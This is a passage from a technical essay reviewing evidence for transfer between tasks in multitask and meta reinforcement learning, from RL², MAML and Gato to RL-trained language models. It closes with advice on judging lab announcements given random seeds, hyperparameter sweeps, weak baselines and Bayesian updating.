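Both gains are measured with the weak accounting, which leaves out pretraining. Training a fresh Coinrun agent on each of the 20 test levels took 40 million steps in all, while pretraining alone took 100 million. On RLBench, the pretrained agents had also learned from five demonstrations of each training task, or 50 in total, while the fresh agent had none in the hardest test. One or two demonstrations of the new task improved the fresh agent's results but made less difference to the pretrained agents. Part of what transferred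 therefore came from demonstrations rather than trial and error.

Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few for the best transfer on RLBench and Atari. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML on Meta-World's held-out tasks, so their conclusion has some support beyond their own three benchmarks.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Two studies of what these agents learn help to explain why the early methods did better on variations than on new tasks.

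Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the memory of an RL² agent acts as a belief about which task it is facing. On this view, the agent learns a good response to each kind of task during training. At test time it identifies the kind of task and uses the matching response, so it would be recognising a task more than learning one.

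They tested the idea by training a second agent whose memory they erased after each episode. From the second episode on, they told this agent which task it was playing, so it didn't need to learn anything from experience. One problem had two arms, only one of which gave a reward. Over ten pulls, this agent and RL² both guessed once and then always chose the right arm, for an average of 9.5 points. They also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. In both problems, telling the agent its task was enough to reproduce what RL² had gained from its memory.

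With only two possible tasks, however, any successful agent has to behave this way, so the experiment can't rule out a more general learning procedure in agents trained on thousands of tasks. The idea is more persuasive as an explanation of known failures, since an agent would have no suitable response to select for a task it had never trained on. Alver and Precup cite an experiment in which a simulated ant trained with RL² to run forward could not then run backward, and they explain the poor results on Meta-World in the same way.

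In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) similarly asked whether MAML's starting weights allow large, useful changes on each new task or already contain the necessary features. When they froze every layer except the last during adaptation, accuracy on a standard image-classification test with one example per class fell only from 46.9% to 46.3%.

They then built a simpler method, ANIL, that adapts only the last layer during training as well. The table gives average rewards over three seeds on three common reinforcement learning tests. Higher rewards are better, so negative scores are better the closer they are to zero.

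| Method | Cheetah, direction | Cheetah, speed | Reaching a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 170.4 | −139.0 | −20.3 |
| ANIL | 363.2 | −120.9 | −20.1 |

Adapting the earlier layers brought no benefit on any of these tests. MAML seems to have succeeded mainly by learning features that suited all the tasks in the set, which is also the goal of multitask pretraining. It would have more difficulty with a task that needs new features. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from images. The image experiments also gave meta-learning some support, because ordinary multitask training, with no adaptation to individual tasks, produced worse features than random weights did.

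### Larger memories and wider training

The early failures do not show that adaptation through memory has to stay narrow, because the first agents had small memories and few kinds of task to learn from. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) says that recurrent networks remain the default for meta-RL and generalise strongly to "new task instances". *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) argues for a stronger version, in which the agent's experience determines the weights of its policy. Its objective is still the reward on tasks from one distribution, so a better score does not necessarily mean better learning outside that distribution.

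DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) changed both the memory and the tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes training the agent in XLand 2.0, a simulator with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent sees a 3D world in the first person and earns reward only while it satisfies a goal. Each task can have its own rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

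AdA uses the same basic procedure as RL². During training it makes up to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between them. It has a transformer instead of a plain recurrent network, so it can use information from particular moments in its past. An automatic curriculum selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. For the first 4 billion steps, the agent also learns from a smaller, already trained agent.

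After training, AdA could solve unseen, hand-written tasks with its weights frozen. It adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. Plain recurrent networks failed to adapt in this world, and the researchers found that the memory design, the curriculum and the range of training tasks all mattered. This suggests that the early agents were weak partly because of their small memories and narrow training.

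AdA's result goes well beyond choosing between two directions. Six attempts of 40 seconds amount to 1,800 steps, about a thousandth of what the Coinrun agents had for one new level. But AdA was tested in the same simulator it trained in, with the same controls, the same language for goals and new rules of the same form. Its success doesn't show that it could learn an Atari game as quickly, and the comparison with people leaves out its billions of earlier training steps.

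More recent researchers often call this approach in-context reinforcement learning. A transformer reads a record of its recent actions and rewards and adjusts its behaviour without changing its weights. *Vintix II* (2026) trains such a model on over 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. It reserves another 46 tasks for testing and reports substantially better results on unseen tasks than earlier in-context models. A 2025 predecessor had done well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. The claim in *Vintix II* covers both unseen tasks and known tasks with changed settings, so an average over the two would overstate how well the model handles new tasks.

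Similarity between tasks still matters. In *One for All* (2026), models trained on one Meta-World task transferred well among four tasks that involved placing or sliding objects but failed at pressing a button. The four tasks also shared a setting in the paper's mathematical model of the tasks, while the button task needed a very different one. The set of tasks is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that sharing a robot arm and a table does not guarantee transfer.

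*LatentGym* (2026) offers the most direct recent evidence that the outer level of meta-learning can help. It tests language models on sequences of ten related tasks that share a hidden property, so experience with the early tasks should help with the later ones. One model was trained by reinforcement learning on single tasks and another on whole sequences, with a reward that depended on all ten results. Only the model trained on sequences learned to improve from task to task. Multitask practice can give an agent useful features, but in this experiment the model learned to use recent experience only when training rewarded it for doing so.

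## Transfer in large models trained on many tasks

IMPALA's network had about 1.6 million weights and learned only by trial and error. From 2022, researchers trained far larger networks on hundreds of tasks, mostly using recordings of other agents or people. Later, they started from models already trained on large amounts of text and images. Scores rose, but a larger network or better data can raise a multitask agent's score without any transfer between tasks.

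### Gato and its Atari-only counterpart

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a network with about 1.2 billion weights. DeepMind trained it on 604 control tasks, including Atari games, DeepMind Lab, Meta-World and a real robot arm. Text and captioned images made up about 15% of its training data.

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A program first turns words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of numbered tokens. The network then learns to predict each token from the ones before it by minimising

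L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. The formula contains no reward. Reinforcement learning experts had produced the recordings for the simulated tasks, and Gato learned to imitate them. As with policy distillation, success of this kind can't show that learning many tasks by trial and error helps.

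Gato was trained on 604 tasks and scored above half of the expert level on more than 450 of them. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 games, almost twice as many. On the other seven, the experts that supplied the training recordings were also below human level.

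The two agents probably did not train on the same amount of data per game. Only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari, so the Atari-only agent may have seen each game far more often. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. Even so, there is no sign in this comparison that training on the other domains helped with Atari.

A much smaller network, with 79 million weights, averaged a 96.6% success rate across all 50 Meta-World tasks after training only on recordings from 50 single-task experts. Shared agents that learned from reward had succeeded far less often. As with the distilled Atari students of 2015, it was much easier to train one network to copy existing policies than to have it learn them from reward.

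Reed and colleagues tested Gato on four tasks left out of its training. They fine-tuned a version with 364 million weights on a limited number of demonstrations of each task, and compared it with networks that had different pretraining or none.

| Held-out task | Pretrained on all data | Pretrained on the same domain | Pretrained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Best | Second best | No better than no pretraining |
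| Assembly (Meta-World) | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Foraging for apples (DeepMind Lab) | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Better than no pretraining |
| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Data from other domains added some benefit on the first two tasks but none on the third. On Boxing, even pretraining on other Atari games seemed to hurt, which fits the mixed results of earlier attempts at transfer between Atari games. Text and image data helped only in DeepMind Lab, where the scenes look fairly natural, as Reed and colleagues point out.

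Gato's most striking gain was on the real robot. Its pretraining data only showed the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, while an agent trained on that task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. The transfer is large, but the new task differed from the old one mainly in the colours and shapes of the blocks.

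Gato also showed little of the quick adaptation that meta-RL aims for. In early tests on new environments, prompting it with a demonstration, without changing its weights, did not significantly improve its performance. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens, which sometimes covered just a few moments of a game.

### Stored play from 41 Atari games

In the same month, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) described a Google network that learned 41 Atari games from recorded play. The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of training, so they included bad play as well as good. The network learned to predict the future return, the next action and the reward from the last four frames.

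Imitating such data directly would reproduce its mistakes. During play, the agent instead chooses a target return R by favouring high values that are still plausible. It samples R according to

log P(R | recent play) + κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)

and then picks an action that would be likely if R were the true return. With κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, a target 12 points higher gets a bonus of 1, which multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7.

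The largest version, with 200 million weights, reached 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games. The play in its training data averaged 101% on the same measure. The agent improved on its data by selecting the better play in it, so the improvement isn't evidence of transfer. A version of the network that only imitated the recordings did worse on 31 of the 41 games.

Separate agents for each game still scored highest. They used other algorithms, so the gap doesn't measure transfer precisely, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their best shared agents sometimes fell short of agents trained on one task. Lee and colleagues also trained a shared agent by trial and error, using an IMPALA-style network and about 16 billion frames. Its median score was 68%, slightly below the 70% that the original IMPALA agent had reached on the same games four years earlier.

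The results on new games were more encouraging. Lee and colleagues held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, then fine-tuned the pretrained agents on 1% of the stored data for each game. All of the pretrained agents beat a conservative Q-learning (CQL) agent trained from scratch. The decision transformer did best, but its lead over that baseline reflects both pretraining and a different learning method. The fairest comparison, between CQL with and without pretraining, also favoured pretraining.

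The number of earlier tasks may explain why this worked better than pretraining on a single game, as it may in the experiments of Nauman and colleagues. The agents also didn't have to discover successful play, because the stored data already contained it. The comparison leaves out 4.1 billion steps of pretraining data.

Larger CQL networks did worse on the new games, while larger decision transformers did better. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) soon challenged the idea that Q-learning was the problem by showing that a modified version could perform better with larger networks on 40 Atari games.

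### An open model and a shared handicap

Jack of All Trades (JAT) is an openly available model similar to Gato, with about a sixth as many weights. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) trained it to imitate experts in four control domains and also trained it on text and images.

| Domain | JAT's score relative to its experts |
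|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 99.0% |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies and robots) | 84.8% |
| Meta-World | 65.5% |
| Atari | 14.1% |

JAT learned BabyAI fastest, reaching 90% after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect strong positive transfer among these similar tasks, but say they have no proof. BabyAI might just be easier to imitate. Writing two years after Gato, they also say they know of no work that demonstrates transfer across domains in generalist agents.

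JAT failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, including basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unable to distinguish the tasks, since they all have the same kinds of observation and action. An expert trained on basketball alone doesn't have to identify the task, so a shared agent can score below it even when the tasks don't interfere with each other during training.

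*DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar handicap in shared agents that learn from stored Meta-World data. These agents identify a task from a short recording of it, called a prompt, which usually has the same length for every task. A prompt length of 5 was enough for 100% success at reaching, but pushing a coffee cup needed a length of 30 to reach 80%. Wang and colleagues let the length adapt and improved how the agent chooses prompts and target returns. With good training data, their agent scored 11.73% higher than HarmoDT, the previous best shared method. Like many recent Meta-World results, this compares shared methods only with each other.

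### More weights or more tasks

Gato improved steadily as Reed and colleagues increased its size from 79 million to 364 million and then 1.18 billion weights, with the same amount of training. Lee and colleagues found the same for decision transformers with 10 million to 200 million weights. Both groups kept the tasks the same, so their curves measure the benefit of size. Extra weights can raise the experts' scores too. Suppose a larger network raises the shared agent's score from 40% to 70% and the experts' score from 60% to 80%. The shared agent gains 30 points, but transfer, its score minus the experts' score, rises only from −20 to −10 points.

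The humanoid experiments of Nauman and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects because they varied both network size and the number of tasks. Training on more tasks helped, most clearly when the network was large enough. McLean and colleagues' counts of dormant units suggest that a large network may in turn need varied tasks. Neither result suggests that size alone produces transfer.

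*Kinetix* (2024) tests whether an agent trained on many tasks can learn new ones faster, without help from text or recorded play. Its general agent was trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated physics puzzles and control problems. The experimenters then fine-tuned it on each of several larger, held-out levels and, for comparison, trained a new agent from scratch on each level, with five seeds.

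The general agent usually learned faster than agents trained from scratch. On difficult versions of two standard walking and hopping tasks, it failed at first but became competent with practice, which the agents trained from scratch did not do consistently. Earlier training slowed it down on one level, where it had to steer around large obstacles with a thruster. The most ambitious early announcements had claimed this kind of gain, in which training by reward helps an agent learn new tasks. But all the levels have the same simulated physics, and the comparison does not count the general agent's 5 billion steps of earlier practice.

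### Video games with a pretrained model

DeepMind's SIMA agents follow written instructions in commercial video games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes the first version, which learned by imitating people in more than ten 3D worlds, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. Most instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out. The tests covered 1,485 tasks in seven of the worlds.

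Even this version did not learn everything from the games, because it included one model already trained to match images with text and another trained to predict video. The games also shared basic skills such as moving around and gathering resources, which makes transfer more plausible than it is between Atari games.

The second version depends much more on pretraining. For *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind's SIMA Team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's language models, mainly on recordings of people playing games. The researchers also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data and found this crucial for preserving the model's language and reasoning abilities. They report that SIMA 2 comes much closer to human performance than SIMA 1 and can carry out tasks in games it has never trained on.

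The SIMA Team measured this in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 tasks in Minecraft. Both games involve skills that SIMA 2 had practised in other games, such as gathering materials and making tools. But Gemini had already learned about Minecraft from its original training data, and the team chose the game partly to see how far the agent could use that knowledge. Success in Minecraft could therefore come from Gemini's existing knowledge, practice in other games, or both.

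SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1 doesn't show how much each of these sources contributed, because the two agents have different underlying models and training data. To measure transfer between games, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of the same Gemini model on a single game and another on many games, with the same amount of data from the game they test. To measure transfer to a new game, they would need to vary the number of training games and also test Gemini without any game training.

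The SIMA Team also gives pretraining much of the credit in its history of the field. *SIMA 2* states that early deep learning agents trained from scratch "largely failed to generalize" beyond their training settings, and that researchers turned to pretrained models to address this. DeepMind had presented several of those early agents as steps toward general agents.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

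Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other skills, which again raises the question of transfer between tasks. They can train one model on all the skills together, or train separate experts and then merge them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares these options using Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

The experimenters first fine-tuned the model on 14 million worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train five experts, one each for mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. They also trained a mixed model on all five domains in the same way. Automatic checks supplied the rewards, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one. The table compares the mixed model with the expert for each benchmark's domain.

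| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Expert | Mixed model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | +3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | −2.3 |
| HLE (science) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | +0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
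| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | +2.6 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | +1.7 |
| BFCL v3 (tools) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

On average, the mixed model scored one point higher than the experts. It trained for 1,000 steps and each expert for 400, but it divided its steps among five domains. Mathematics problems made up a quarter of the pooled data, so if the batches followed that proportion, the mixed model had about 250 steps' worth of mathematics. By the same calculation, it had less practice than the expert in every domain. This is good evidence of positive transfer in mathematics, where the experimenters averaged scores over 64 attempts per problem. Several other benchmarks used only one attempt per problem, so differences of a point or two there could be chance.

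The mixed model's advantage also depended on how long the experts trained. The experimenters merged the five experts into a single model and compared it with the mixed one. When each expert had trained for 200 steps, or 1,000 in total, the mixed model led by 4.15 points. When each had trained for 400, the best merged model scored 61.57 and the mixed model 61.18, but the mixed model needed 58.3% as much computing time. As with the shared and separate agents on Meta-World, the difference in scores nearly vanished with more training, and the clearer benefit was in efficiency.

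The mixed model and the mathematics expert differed much more on individual problems than on average. *To Mix or To Merge* says that, of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the mixed model did better than the expert on 16, worse on 11 and the same on three, but the success rates it lists for each problem give 12, nine and nine. On three problems, the mixed model's success rate was 41 to 50 points higher. Without those three, the expert would have had the higher average.

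Mixed training also damaged an ability that the usual benchmarks don't measure. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could judge whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model averaged 83.3 before reinforcement learning. The single-domain experts scored between 77.0 and 91.1, but the mixed model scored 58.1. The paper treats the mixed model's low score as a sign of interference between domains.

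Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found much more interference when they trained models on both mathematics and open-ended chat. They rewarded correct mathematics answers and used another model to rate the chat responses. The table shows average scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The single-domain scores are calculated from the gaps that Cai and colleagues report.

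| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 61.7 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both together | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Both together, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

Training on mathematics after chat cost the model about 7 points on chat, a loss Cai and colleagues call forgetting. When mathematics came first, the model finished 9.6 points behind one trained on chat alone, which they call rigidity. Mathematics training tends to make a model's output more predictable, while chat training makes it more varied. A model that has narrowed its responses may try too few alternatives to learn chat well.

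Training on both domains together did not solve the problem, because the mixed model still scored below the experts. It was trained on as much data from each domain as that domain's expert, so this is negative transfer at equal data per task. Even when 90% of the training examples were mathematics, the mixed model scored below the mathematics expert.

The group's remedy, modular gradient surgery, applies PCGrad separately to each part of the network. With this method, the mixed model scored 2.7 points above the chat expert but 1.7 points below the mathematics expert. Ordinary PCGrad had already raised the chat score to 49.4, so applying it separately to each part accounts for only a little of the improvement.

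The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Mathematics, coding and science all benefit from careful reasoning toward an answer that a program can check, while a good chat response may need a different style. The models also started from different points. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that its 14 million worked examples may have affected how much the domains helped each other. Neither study isolates these causes, but together they suggest that transfer depends on which tasks share a network, even when the network has billions of weights.

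In *SEAgent* (2025), a study of agents that operate computer software, a model trained by reinforcement learning on all the programs at once did worse than specialists trained on one program each, much as in the early Atari experiments. The researchers then trained the specialists first, copied their successful behaviour into one model, and continued its reinforcement learning across several programs. This model beat the combined specialists. The first two steps are close to policy distillation.

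### What the model knew beforehand

The Qwen3-4B results give a rough idea of how little of a modern model's ability comes from sharing reinforcement learning across tasks. On AIME 2024, the original pretrained model scored 9.7%. Worked examples raised this to 56.0%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it to 77.7%. Adding the other four domains, the step that corresponds to IMPALA's claim, raised it to 81.2%, which was about 5% of the total improvement. These shares depend on the order of the steps, but all the steps built on a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

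Reinforcement learning might not have worked without that preparation. *To Mix or To Merge* notes that the original model could barely write well-formed code or use tools correctly, so it would have earned few useful rewards. IMPALA's agents started with random weights and had to find their first rewards by luck. A method that improves a capable language model may do little for a randomly initialized network, and vice versa.

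The baselines have changed too. IMPALA's experts had each learned only one task, whereas the mathematics expert in the Qwen experiment had already learned from text on many subjects and from worked examples in coding, science and conversation. The mixed model had the same broad training, so the difference between the two models' scores doesn't measure its benefit. A small difference could mean either that varied experience helps little or that the earlier training had already provided most of what the other tasks could teach.

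Pretraining on text is arguably a form of multitask learning, and its success gives some support to the early researchers' broader hope, since predicting text on many subjects prepares a model to learn new skills. But learning games by trial and error is a different process and needs different evidence. The success of pretraining can't show whether IMPALA's navigation tasks helped one another, or explain away IMPALA's losses on Atari.

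A direct test would train a modern network from random weights by reward alone, on many tasks together and on each one separately, with equal data per task. Nauman and colleagues come closest to this test for tasks learned together, and *Kinetix* comes closest for tasks learned later. Both found positive transfer, most clearly among tasks that share a simulator.

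## How far an announcement should change a belief

A researcher who read DeepMind's post on IMPALA in February 2018 had to decide how much to believe before anyone had retrained the experts or compared the agents with better controls. Readers of a new announcement usually can't rerun the experiment either, but they can ask how likely the laboratory was to report a gain even without transfer. In deep reinforcement learning, that probability can be surprisingly high.

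### What luck and code can do

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times to make a simulated two-legged robot run, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference.

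Ten runs can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, so anyone who looks through the splits can probably find a striking one. An experimenter who runs ten seeds and reports the best five makes the same kind of selection, and Henderson and colleagues wrote that reporting only the top runs was "not uncommon". According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

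Some training runs fail completely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) described training an agent on the very simple task of balancing a simulated pendulum. Three of the ten runs failed, although they differed only in their random seed. Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, remarked that "a 30% failure rate counts as working". Suppose a laboratory runs an old method and a new one three times each, and every run has a 30% chance of failing. The new method will have fewer failures than the old one about a third of the time, by luck alone.

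Results depend on the code as well as the random seed. Henderson and colleagues compared three published versions of TRPO on the running task, using the same network, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. On a hopping task, the version that had scored 205 did best. A laboratory could therefore make a new method look good or bad by choosing whose code to use for the baseline. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a study that traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code rather than to PPO's main idea.

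Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much luck affects a short Atari test, in which an agent gets two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs. The group trained five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small sets of those runs to see how much the median score varied. They concluded that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a real improvement took 25 runs when the improvement was 25%, and 100 runs when it was 10%.

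Small samples can also shift the median in one direction. With five runs, the median for an algorithm called SPR was on average about 3 percentage points higher than with 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

These numbers don't apply directly to IMPALA, because they come from short training, where scores vary more. But few laboratories have the computing power to repeat long training. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They recommend that researchers with few runs report a range of plausible scores instead of a single figure, and use the interquartile mean, which is less sensitive to luck than the median.

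Many researchers still don't report repeating their training runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examines 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and finds evidence of repeated runs in one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the other 27. It suggests that the cost of computing may partly explain the difference.

### The best run of a sweep

Luck has more influence when experimenters try many settings and report the best result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The expected score of the best run then rises with the number of runs.

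| Runs in the sweep | Expected score of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 25 | 70 |
| 45 | 72 |
| 243 | 78 |

Fernando and colleagues tried 45 settings for the controls and 243 for PathNet on Atari, and the last two rows use those numbers. With these invented scores, PathNet would score 6 points higher than the controls even if it were no better.

Giving both methods the same number of runs reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it, because an unstable method can look much better than a stable one with the same average. If the new method had a standard deviation of 20, its best run out of 25 would score about 89, compared with 70 for the baseline.

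Part of the best run's lead may come from better settings, and that part should persist when the run is repeated with new seeds. If settings and seeds contribute equally to the variation, the winner of a 25-run sweep that scored 70 would be expected to score about 60 when rerun. Experimenters can avoid the inflation from lucky seeds by using the sweep only to choose settings and then reporting new runs. The remaining gain still comes from tuning, so a fair test of transfer requires tuning the single-task experts just as thoroughly.

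Reporting the highest score an agent reached during training also favors lucky runs. CURL appeared to beat a rival algorithm, DER, but CURL's inventors had reported this kind of maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can easily introduce such a bias unknowingly when they select and report seeds.

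### From a reported gain to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change a belief. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report if transfer is real) / P(report if transfer is not real)

Suppose a researcher thinks a claim of transfer is 50% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 1. If the transfer is real, the laboratory has an 80% chance of finding and reporting a gain. If it isn't, weak baselines would still produce such a report 40% of the time. After a reported gain, the odds become 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the probability rises to 67%. With better baselines that produce a false gain only 10% of the time, the odds become 8 and the probability 89%. These numbers are illustrative, but the same announcement can justify very different changes of belief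 depending on the baselines.

The final belief also depends on the reader's prior belief. A sceptic who initially gave the claim a 20% chance would raise that to 33% after the report with weak baselines, or to 67% after the one with better baselines.

A false-gain rate of 40% may seem high, but several modest risks can add up to it. Suppose that luck produces a false gain 10% of the time, and that short training, uneven tuning, a poor set of actions and a favourable scoring rule each do the same, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of them produces a false gain is

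1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

How much each risk matters depends on the claim. Training length is especially important for claims about final scores. If a laboratory had stopped the Meta-World comparison of shared and separate SAC agents after a quarter of the training, it would have reported a large gain in "final" score. That gain almost disappeared later in training.

Tuning makes a false gain more likely when only the shared agent benefits from it, as happened with population-based training in the IMPALA experiment. The effect of a poor action set is harder to predict. IMPALA's limited action set makes the original comparison weaker evidence, but nobody knows which side of the comparison it favoured.

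A scoring rule can also shrink the reported gain. Capping scores at the human level can hide an expert's advantage, but in IMPALA it reduced the shared agent's lead. A reader who knew this would have had no reason to raise the false-gain rate because of the cap. Merely counting an experiment's flaws can therefore mislead, because some flaws make a reported gain more convincing.

A gain on 30 tasks in one simulator should have much less effect on beliefs about general agents. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that training on many unrelated tasks usually helps. The probability of transfer among similar tasks is, say, 95% if it does and 70% if it doesn't, since similar tasks could still help each other. With the weak baselines, the laboratory would report a gain 78% of the time if unrelated tasks usually help and 68% of the time if they don't. The report would therefore raise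 the researcher's estimate from 50% to only 53%, and even certainty about transfer in that simulator would raise it to only 58%.

### Questions to ask of an announcement

The table turns these points into questions that a reader can ask before changing a belief.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim? | The laboratory specifies final score, data needed or learning of new tasks | "Positive transfer", with no measure |
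| Which baseline? | Single-task experts with the same algorithm, code and tuning | Scores copied from another paper, or only another shared agent |
| Equal data in what sense? | Frames per task and in total, with curves that have levelled off | One total, or experts that are still improving |
| How many seeds? | Every run, with settings chosen beforehand | The best run, or an unexplained selection |
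| Which test suites are missing? | None; the announcement covers all that the laboratory tried | The announcement covers only the suite with a gain |
| What would count as a replication? | Another group trains both the shared agent and the experts | Someone reruns only the shared agent |

An unreported test suite matters for the same reason as an unreported seed. If a laboratory tries five unrelated suites and each has a 10% chance of showing a false gain, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one false gain to announce. DeepMind's post on IMPALA left out the Atari results, but readers could find them in the paper.

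Researchers can adjust their statistical tests for the number of comparisons they make, but many don't. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) examines 168 papers in a neighbouring field, where programs improve solutions by repeated variation and selection. About half of the papers reported a statistical test, but only 13.69% reported a correction for multiple tests, though some of the others may not have needed one.

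Rerunning a laboratory's code may confirm its numbers, but it will also reproduce any unfair baseline. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that used AI agents to check 133 results from 36 papers. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues in ten of the papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the text. Initially, 85 checks failed, but the auditors thought only 17 of these called for any action by the original researchers. Three of the 48 successful checks also needed clarification or repair. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a result until someone finds out why it failed.

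*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the central claims of machine learning papers, sets a stricter standard of evidence. It instructs the agent to run the smallest meaningful experiment and save its evidence in files. An auditor then ignores the agent's account and traces each number to the command that produced it, which makes it hard to present a mere assertion as a result. However, a small experiment may not settle a claim about what happens after 10 billion frames, and repeating the original comparison won't reveal that its baseline was too weak.

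The most useful replication of a transfer claim retrains both the multitask agent and the baseline, and improves the baseline where it was weak. Suppose the first report, with weak baselines, left a researcher 67% confident in the claim. If another group then finds the same gain with better baselines, the odds rise from 2 to 16 and the probability to 94%. If that group finds no gain, the odds change by a factor of (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.22, and the probability falls to 31%. This assumes that the two experiments can't fail for the same reason, so a second group that copied the first group's expert scores would add much less evidence.

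### When doubt goes too far

Readers can also make too much of a disappointing result. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) gave an AI that could play many games well after training on only one as an example of a breakthrough. It argued that there had been nothing comparable since the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, and that this was evidence against very advanced AI arriving soon.

The argument was reasonable, but its strength depends on how necessary that sort of breakthrough was. Suppose two years without one was 60% likely if advanced AI was close and 90% likely if it was far away. Someone who gave short timelines a 20% chance should then have lowered that chance to 14%. A larger change would make sense only if there was no other likely route to rapid progress.

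AI could improve by routes other than multitask transfer, and most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast it would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

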